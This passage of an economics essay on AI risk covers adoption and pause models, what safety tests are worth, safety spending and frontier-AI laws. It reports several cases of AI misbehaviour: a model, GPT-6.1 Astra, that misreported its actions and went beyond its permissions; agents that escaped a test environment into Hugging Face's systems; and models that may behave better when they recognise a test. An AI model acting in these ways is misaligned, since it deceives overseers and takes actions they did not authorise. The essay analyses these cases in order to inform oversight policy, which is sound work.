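where λ is the yearly chance of the disaster if it is coming at all. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, and set λ at 5 per cent. After ten quiet years μ is 13 per cent, and after forty it is 3 per cent.

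A sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g₁ and g₀ are their respective growth rates. The discount rate is ρ, the chance of being unable to switch back is η, and d is the damage from a disaster as a multiple of N. Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4 per cent, g₀ at 2 per cent and η at one half, and let d range from 1 to 5 across sectors. The rule then gives these waiting times, in years.

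| Growth of the new technology | Safest sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| 3.8% a year | 9 | 48 | 59 |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because planners move into the dangerous sectors only when they are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Full adoption takes longer when the technology grows faster, a result they call surprising. This happens because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a few years' delay loses only a small part of total future output when output is growing quickly.

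The long initial wait comes largely from the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first. If it starts 20 per cent better and grows at 2.6 per cent a year, the safest sector should switch after 3 years instead of 18, and the last after 35 instead of 43. AI is already useful in many jobs, so the case for delay in low-risk work is weaker than the table suggests.

The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate of 4 per cent, so it cannot represent the 10 per cent growth in Jones's model. As growth approaches 4 per cent, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

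Companies switch too early if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which companies bear the square root of the social damage, so a harm of four times output costs the company twice output. Under the same rule, every sector would then have switched after about 31 years at the lower growth rate, or 40 at the higher one. Sectors can also switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would adopt it early.

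A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its companies ignore would correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about every sector. A cruder policy is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman proved that some sandbox always improves on having no regulation when companies ignore part of the harm. They also found that combining a sandbox with a uniform tax works better than either alone, because a uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt.

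### When people learn from use

Planners in that model learn at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans questioned this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), since regulators may discover some harms only after people start using AI. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

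For example, suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and a harm of 4 if AI is dangerous, and that planners value the second period at 0.9 times the first. Without learning, they should adopt AI only if the chance of danger is below 25 per cent. The table gives the best level of first-period adoption above and below that threshold. If AI is dangerous, the laboratory tests in the last two rows have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the danger.

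| How planners learn | Can they undo adoption? | 20% chance of danger | 28% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not | Either | All | None |
| From use | Yes | All | All |
| From use | No | 69% | 42% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | All | None |
| From laboratory tests | No | None | None |

If planners can undo adoption and learn in the laboratory, what they expect to learn doesn't change their first step, because nothing they do now affects the costs or benefits of acting later. This is Webster's result from the climate debate. Learning from use links the two decisions, because adopting now produces information for the next one. This encourages pessimists to try the technology. If adoption is permanent, learning from use also makes optimists more cautious, because they may be unable to abandon the technology if they discover problems.

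Gans's argument works best for harms that societies can observe and respond to, such as the lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity the paper discusses, and badly for a catastrophe that nobody survives to learn from. A developer's own tests, or a release to a few users, fall somewhere in between. In the companion paper *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. This result also depends on the harm being small enough for a company to pay for.

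### Regulators who know less than developers

AI companies usually know more about their own systems than governments do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that learns as its research advances and a regulator that doesn't know what the developer is learning or how fast.

Suppose a project is worth 10 to both the developer and society if it is safe. If it is harmful, the developer loses 5 and society loses 20. The developer will continue as long as the chance of harm is below two thirds, but society would want it to stop once the chance reaches one third. If mildly good news lowers the chance of harm from 60 to 50 per cent, the developer will continue when it should stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, and show that it can lead to unlimited losses for society under many policies, including a tax that rises steadily with the amount of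 research.

The policy with the best guaranteed result is a fixed entry fee and a hard cap on development. The fee does not rise with further research, so a developer that receives bad news is free to stop. The cap stops development however optimistic the developer has become. For AI, the cap could limit the computing used to train a model.

A regulator that also learns can move the cap, but should do so only when its own beliefs change, not because the developer is confident. This is a form of act-then-learn policy, and it gives governments a reason to employ their own experts. The cap's disadvantage is that it also stops developers who have excellent evidence of safety until the regulator is convinced too.

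### Whether going faster can be safer

Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the investment firm Situational Awareness, argue that slowing technology down may increase the total risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they start with a world whose yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on its level of technology. The chance of surviving is

S = e^(−total risk),

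where the total risk is the sum of the yearly risks over all future time. Suppose that the world must pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. If this takes a hundred years, the chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage takes fifty years and the chance is 9.5 per cent. Stopping halfway would leave the world in danger permanently.

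Economic growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last.

The argument is weaker if the danger comes from the act of developing something new. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing faster brings the same risks forward without changing their total, while stopping avoids the later ones. The result also assumes that safety technologies speed up along with everything else. In one example, safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology advances faster. In the simplest version, the chance of survival is 37 per cent if dangerous technology stands still, 14 per cent if it grows with the square root of time, and zero if it grows in proportion to time.

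A pause that covers only frontier AI and leaves safety research running is close to this last case, so the main argument counts little against it. The objection to stopping permanently is stronger. In their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which standing still is perfectly safe, such as Jones's. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Their planners know from the beginning how technology affects risk, so the model has no learning date.

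In the simplest case in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), capability grows with the resources put into research, which are a share of a growing stock. The paper's equations imply that halving this share delays any milestone by at most the time the stock takes to double. If the stock doubles every year, halving the share delays a milestone by at most one year, and cutting it to a quarter delays it by at most two. By Jones's figures, a one-year delay could still be worthwhile if the tests are good enough.

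None of these models includes a race between developers. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race in 2013, in which the most capable team wins and every team can gain ground by skimping on safety. The danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know how close their rivals are. The best pause for a single planner is therefore a poor guide to what one company should do alone, much as the best global carbon price is a poor guide for one country.

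### Guessed probabilities

Critics can object that all these results rest on invented probabilities. Jones describes the yearly chances of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* as "completely made up". Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of about 100.

Jones responds in the spending paper by trying many values. In ten million simulations, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent and wide ranges for the other assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. If the risk can be as high as 10 per cent, the average rises to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and the best level is zero in 13 per cent of the runs.

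This is a partial answer because the ranges are also guesses. With the other assumptions held at their main values, raising the risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent increases optimal spending from zero to about 40 per cent of GDP. Optimal spending stays at zero until the risk reaches roughly a quarter of 1 per cent.

However, each simulation assumes that planners know the risk before they act. Planners who are unsure must choose a single level of spending, which in Jones's equations depends on the average risk. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the risk is 0.1 per cent, but allows a 10 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent, faces an average risk of about 1.1 per cent. In the model, that person should spend about 17 per cent of GDP. A sceptic of such spending therefore has to be very sure that the risk is tiny, or doubt that spending would reduce it. The second position is easier to defend, because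 nobody has measured the effect of spending on that scale.

The objection applies less to Jones's earlier paper, which gives the largest acceptable risk and leaves readers to supply the actual one. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Both figures are above the limit if AI only speeds up growth and γ is 2 or 3, but well below the limit if AI also halves the death rate. For anyone who accepts the survey, the decision depends more on what AI will do for medicine than on whether the risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

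Acemoglu and Lensman's timetable for adoption depends heavily on the starting chance of a disaster, but their result that adoption is gradual does not. At the lower growth rate, full adoption takes 43 years if that chance is 20 per cent, 32 years if it is 10 per cent, and 9 years if it is 1 per cent.

Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy, the regulator doesn't have to guess what developers will learn, but still has to start from some probability that the technology is harmful. The cap depends on that probability, so two governments following the same method can set very different limits.

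## AI safety research as early information and cheaper protection

Governments would agree on limits for AI more easily if they had better evidence of the danger, and AI safety research can supply some of it. Safety researchers also develop methods that make AI systems less dangerous, which makes later precaution cheaper. Evidence can justify a larger or smaller first step, depending on what researchers find, while the prospect of cheaper protection is usually a reason to take a smaller one.

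### What a test is worth

In the worked example with a one in five chance of danger, knowing the truth at the start is worth 6.7 to planners who would otherwise hedge. But real tests of AI models make mistakes. Suppose planners can run a test before they take the first step, and it catches 80 per cent of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe ones. Among 100 such cases, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them and 8 of the 80 safe ones. A warning is therefore right 16 times out of 24, which raises the chance of danger from 20 to 67 per cent. An all-clear is wrong 4 times out of 76, so it lowers the chance to about 5 per cent.

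The best first step is 1.67 units without a test, but 4.0 after a warning and 0.5 after an all-clear. The test lowers the expected cost from 16.7 to 13.4, so it is worth 3.3, about half as much as perfect information, even though it is wrong 12% of the time. Statisticians call this reduction the expected value of sample information. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that researchers subtract the cost of collecting the data from it.

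| Dangerous cases caught | False alarms in safe cases | Expected cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 16.7 | – |
| 40% | 10% | 15.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 10% | 13.4 | 3.3 |
| 80% | None | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 10% | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| 100% | None | 10.0 | 6.7 |

If the test catches half as many of the dangerous cases, it loses three quarters of its value. This matters for AI because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and acknowledges shortcomings in each of the company's methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

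The test helps less if planners overestimate how many dangerous cases it catches. If it catches 40 per cent but planners still believe it catches 80, their expected cost is 16.5, barely lower than with no test. If it catches less than about 38 per cent, they would do better without it, because they relax too much after an all-clear.

Few researchers have estimated what AI tests are worth, and no published study seems to give a figure in dollars, as Nordhaus and Popp did for climate research. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) comes closest, with a formal model of what testing reveals. It treats a test result as a lower bound on ability, because an AI model that fails a dangerous task might succeed with better prompting or more attempts. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that game theory could contribute a lot to this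 field, especially in checking whether test results support a developer's argument that a model is safe.

In a recent paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan estimates the loss that results when a regulator doesn't know how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The regulator promises that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling of about 1 per cent, and that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late. The numbers come mostly from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

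If the regulator can be sure only that safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as in Gan's main case, keeping both promises costs customers 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If it can be sure of the main case, the cost is 4.1 per cent, so evidence confirming that case would save customers about 9 per cent of that value. These figures depend on forecasters' guesses, but they suggest that studying how well safety methods work may be worth as much as studying how dangerous AI is.

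### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 internal testing led OpenAI to drop the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex. Researchers had raised concerns during the tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

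In *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Lü Qian (2026) described two results that had worsened. The model didn't always report its actions truthfully. It also sometimes went beyond the task without the user's permission, and tried to use outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

In terms of the worked example, OpenAI got a warning and took the larger first step. It could do so because it had decided beforehand that test results would affect its decisions. It had already required the earlier GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before employees could use it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on tests of hacking ability, recommends designing each test around the decision it will inform. Otherwise, a test can be accurate but worthless because nobody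 acts on the result.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether the warning was right, since the model never reached the public. The tests may not have been the only reason for holding it back. OpenAI made its announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, while the industry was under pressure to answer for its models. The precaution seems to have set the company back only a little. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. However, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

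Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not make this decision. The worked example supports this argument: after the same warning, a developer who would bear only a quarter of the later cost would take 1.4 units of precaution instead of 4.0. A test used by such a developer is therefore worth less to society than the table suggests. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company let outside assessors, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, begin work inside it. They can check whether the warnings are real, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

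Refusing to release a model also comes late, because the model already exists and someone could steal or misuse it. On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

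### What cheaper precaution is worth

Suppose that research halves the cost of whatever precaution remains for the second stage. The table leaves out the cost of the research itself.

| What planners have at a one in five chance of danger | Best first step | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| The test (80% caught, 10% false alarms) | 4.0 after a warning, 0.5 after an all-clear | 13.4 |
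| Research that halves later costs | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| Both | 2.5 after a warning, 0.26 after an all-clear | 7.9 |

Halving the later cost saves 7.6, more than perfect information would. Even a 23 per cent reduction would be worth as much as the test. Research of this kind is valuable because it helps most when costs are highest, and planners don't have to know in advance whether they will be.

The two payoffs are partial substitutes. The test saves 3.3 on its own but only 1.1 once research has made precaution cheaper, because mistakes then cost less to correct. Cheaper protection also reduces the best first step by almost half, much as research shifts some emissions cuts to later years in Goulder and Mathai's climate model. Developers can reasonably cite this to take fewer precautions now, but only if somebody is doing the research. A company that takes the smaller first step of 0.91 and then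 finds that precaution is no cheaper faces an expected cost of 17.4, more than if it had ignored the research.

### Starting early or waiting for better models

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommended training more safety researchers before anyone builds an AI that far exceeds human ability. Experienced researchers take time to train, even with more funding. About 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022, according to an estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If that number grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take almost nine years to reach 4,000.

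Some methods also have to be developed before they are needed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped the runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Many projects were waiting for more secure computing environments, and safety research was among the work that had to move.

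OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs it thought riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. After the incident, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models above a certain level of ability. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and refer anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI could extend this system within weeks partly because researchers had already spent years learning to read models' internal activity. If the company had built the stronger environments earlier, it would probably have avoided much of the delay.

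The case for waiting is that researchers learn more from the models they will eventually have to control. Early methods may not work on later systems, and more capable models can do some of the research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years earlier. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

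Gan's model lets us compare the two cases. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The company can pause development once, for a year, and move the freed computing power to safety research. The table shows the fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

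| As models improve | Best month to pause | Fall if the pause comes at the start | Fall if it comes in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stays equally productive and early knowledge keeps its value | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Research becomes three times as productive | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Half of early knowledge becomes useless | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Both | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Knowledge gained early protects every later model, so better research opportunities later are not enough to justify waiting. Waiting is clearly better only if much of the early knowledge also becomes useless, and even then starting too early loses about 3 percentage points. Losing half of the early knowledge reduces the result by about 16 points. Researchers therefore gain more by choosing methods likely to work on later models than by getting the timing exactly right.

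A short pause in the last month or two of the scenario increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

Early safety methods can last, as human feedback training did. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried it in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. It later became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. This also made chatbots much easier to sell, so the method probably sped up the whole industry. Gan's comparison leaves out such side effects, while *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes safety research as unlikely to backfire. The 2017 method makes that claim doubtful for research that improves products, though it is still plausible for tests and monitoring.

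Relying on AI to do the research is also risky because the systems best able to help are the ones whose trustworthiness is in question, so people have to check their results. People may have little time for that, since METR estimates that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic.

### How much companies spend

Published figures for safety spending are few and old. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, when companies were spending billions to make AI more capable. It also cites a 2024 estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Spending is certainly higher now. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored, and at a company of its size that alone probably costs more than $50 million a year. But monitoring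 is a running cost, and it adds to knowledge only when researchers study the results.

Economic models support far larger sums. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates that if AI has even a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, and Jones's main case implies similar spending. Ten per cent of American consumption is about $2 trillion, more than any research field could absorb, so most of it would have to pay for other precautions, such as slower development.

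Other proposals would reserve a share of companies' existing spending for safety. In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company reserves 25 per cent of its computing power for published safety research and 70 per cent for customers, leaving 5 per cent for building stronger models. No leading company appears to have adopted either share. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received that much.

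Gan's figures suggest what a company might achieve by giving a larger share of its computing power to safety research. Gan assumes that the normal share is 5 per cent and that doubling it would less than double the speed of learning.

| Share of computing power for safety research | Months to halve the danger from a given model |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 |
| 25% | 5.0 |
| 33% | 4.5 |
| 55% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.9 |

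Moving from 5 to 25 per cent saves three months on each halving, while moving from 25 to 33 per cent saves two weeks. If the real curve is similar, getting companies to spend a substantial share matters much more than whether that share is a quarter or a third. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions could count as safety or as product development, and companies would have an incentive to choose the more convenient label. A rule that counted only published work would be easier to check but would exclude research that is dangerous to publish, such as detailed ways of defeating safeguards.

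### Whether rules or customers bring more research

Aghion, Calel, Dechezleprêtre and others compared many companies that faced different prices or rules, and found that higher fuel prices and Europe's carbon market led companies to patent more clean technology. There seems to be no comparable study for AI safety, and one would be hard to do because only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and most of them face the same laws.

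Accidents have had the clearest effect on safety research so far. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its next model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Relying on accidents to prompt research is dangerous, because the money comes only after something has gone wrong, and a severe enough accident might leave no chance to use what people learned.

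In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It said that some of those practices went beyond legal requirements, which suggests that the law was not yet forcing it to do much more. Disclosure may still encourage research indirectly, if companies don't want to publish an embarrassing account of their safeguards.

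Customers probably pay for some kinds of safety research. An assistant that lies about what it has done or exceeds its permissions is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix both faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to add safeguards to Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September that make it harder for rivals to copy the model's abilities, as Lü Qian reported. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, or for research on dangers that only later models will pose, much as a carbon price on power stations did little to support the inventors of batteries. Governments and charities will probably have to fund most of that work.

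## Measures that keep later limits on frontier AI possible

Governments that decide in a few years to restrict frontier AI will need to know who is training which models, on which chips, and whether a company that says it has stopped has done so. No government could assemble all of this information in a week. A carbon tax cuts emissions as soon as it starts, but most of a near-term hedge on AI would be laws, records and equipment that make a later limit workable. Three American states and the European Union have already passed some of these laws, and several of the remaining measures would cost very little.

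### Published plans and incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company to publish a safety framework if it trains a frontier AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earns over $500 million a year. The law has been in force since January 2026. The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. California Assembly committee staff pointed out that the bill prescribes no particular standards, so a company with a weak plan complies as long as it publishes the plan and follows it.

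SB 53 makes it easier to write binding standards later, because regulators will have seen several years of plans and accidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the "evidence dilemma" behind the law. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. The law costs little, since the largest developers already published such plans, and legislators can amend or repeal it. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of incidents and consider each year whether new evidence calls for new definitions, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law therefore follows the act-then-learn approach, but with a review every year instead of on a single date.

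The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with California's text almost word for word, and legislators won back only a few tougher provisions, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts. The final act dropped the ban on unsafe releases, so from January 2027 it will let New York find out about a dangerous model but not block its release.

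| Law | Incident reports due | Outside audit | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None | $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Outside evaluators under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since August 2026 |

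The state definitions leave out many of the incidents from which regulators could learn most. Illinois and California, in nearly the same words, count the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make it work) or the loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, they injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under these definitions only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The European code is better here because a hedge relies on warnings that arrive before the harm, and companies that follow the code must report stolen weights within five days even if nobody gets hurt.

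California also set up no inspections. The state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. At the federal level, President Trump's AI task force also told companies in October to disclose incidents, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

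### Outside audits

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

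Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. They don't have to judge whether its models are safe, so a developer that follows a poor framework passes. The audits are still a useful hedge because few people have done this work, and a government that later wants to require an auditor's approval for each release will need experienced auditors. Developers bear the cost, including a fee, which an earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly set at their share of the state's expenses. The arrangement is easy to replace because developers may instead follow a federal law that is at least as strict.

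Some developers may have auditors within weeks. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On 3 December, the companies and the Trump AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Because the accord is not binding, a company can dismiss its auditor at any time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued in a September letter to the Senate that audits must be mandatory for this reason.

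### The power to hold back a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers protect the option to stop a model later, and the Commission can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

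The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during that stage. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped test environments. The investigations may show whether the exemption covers a test that harms outsiders.

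No American regulator has comparable power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create it by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them.

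The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office, require developers to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, such as computing power. This provision is the closest thing in American legislation to an emissions cap, and it could stop a company from handing AI research over entirely to AI.

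Hiring evaluators requires relatively little money. A federal proposal from June would have given CAISI $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per American, compared with its current budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it logical for a government that tests models to have the expertise to do so. A pace limit could require a far larger sacrifice, because it would delay AI's benefits. But a government could hire evaluators now and decide on a limit later, and it would need them to measure how fast capabilities were growing.

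Measurement is an obstacle. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or self-improving AI, and that the proposal would have CAISI develop them later alongside the companies it measures. The institute added that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents and that the government had still not settled which incidents count. Evaluators could settle some of these questions before a pace limit exists.

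The SAFE draft would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Gan's entire scenario of rapid progress takes no longer than that. The sponsors published the draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, but have not formally introduced it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters of all three proposals will have to start again in the next one. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the draft as a floor, which would leave states free to go further.

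A halting order also works only if the developer can still stop the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Building this ability into a system early costs much less than adding it after hospitals and banks depend on the system.

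### Security of model weights

Once someone steals a model's weights or its developer publishes them, no government can recall the model or restrict it. Better security therefore protects nearly every other measure in the hedge, and developers can relax it later if the danger turns out to be small.

Protecting model weights from theft requires effort now. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of protection. According to the report, the highest level, against the most capable states, would take years to reach and would need help from national security agencies. Strict security also slows research, because fewer people can work with the model and they must use isolated machines.

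American law has almost no enforceable standards for securing model weights. Illinois requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights but doesn't set a standard for that protection, and California's law is similar. Regulators could require stronger security in stages as models become more dangerous, but the work takes so long that a developer who begins when a model becomes dangerous will finish too late.

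### Chip registers and proof of a halt

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips in one place or a few linked ones, so a government could limit training by limiting the use of such clusters, but it would first have to know where they are. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ operations in the state laws in about 12 days at full speed, or five weeks at a more realistic third of full speed. The threshold would therefore have covered any site that could train a frontier model quickly.

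The Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the rule was final. No comparable public register of clusters appears to exist. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations, which gives the Commission a record of models but not of chips.

Reporting would mean some paperwork for the few companies with such clusters, and a government could destroy the records if it had no use for them. Reconstructing the records years later, after owners have resold the chips, would be much harder. Hashim and colleagues reported that in the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips sold to a company called Megaspeed that may have gone to China, and that Huang denied knowing about this.

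A register also makes it possible to verify a halt. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip regularly store a fingerprint of the weights it is using. Developers would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would compare fingerprints from a random sample of chips with these records, and repeat parts of the calculation to check that the records are accurate.

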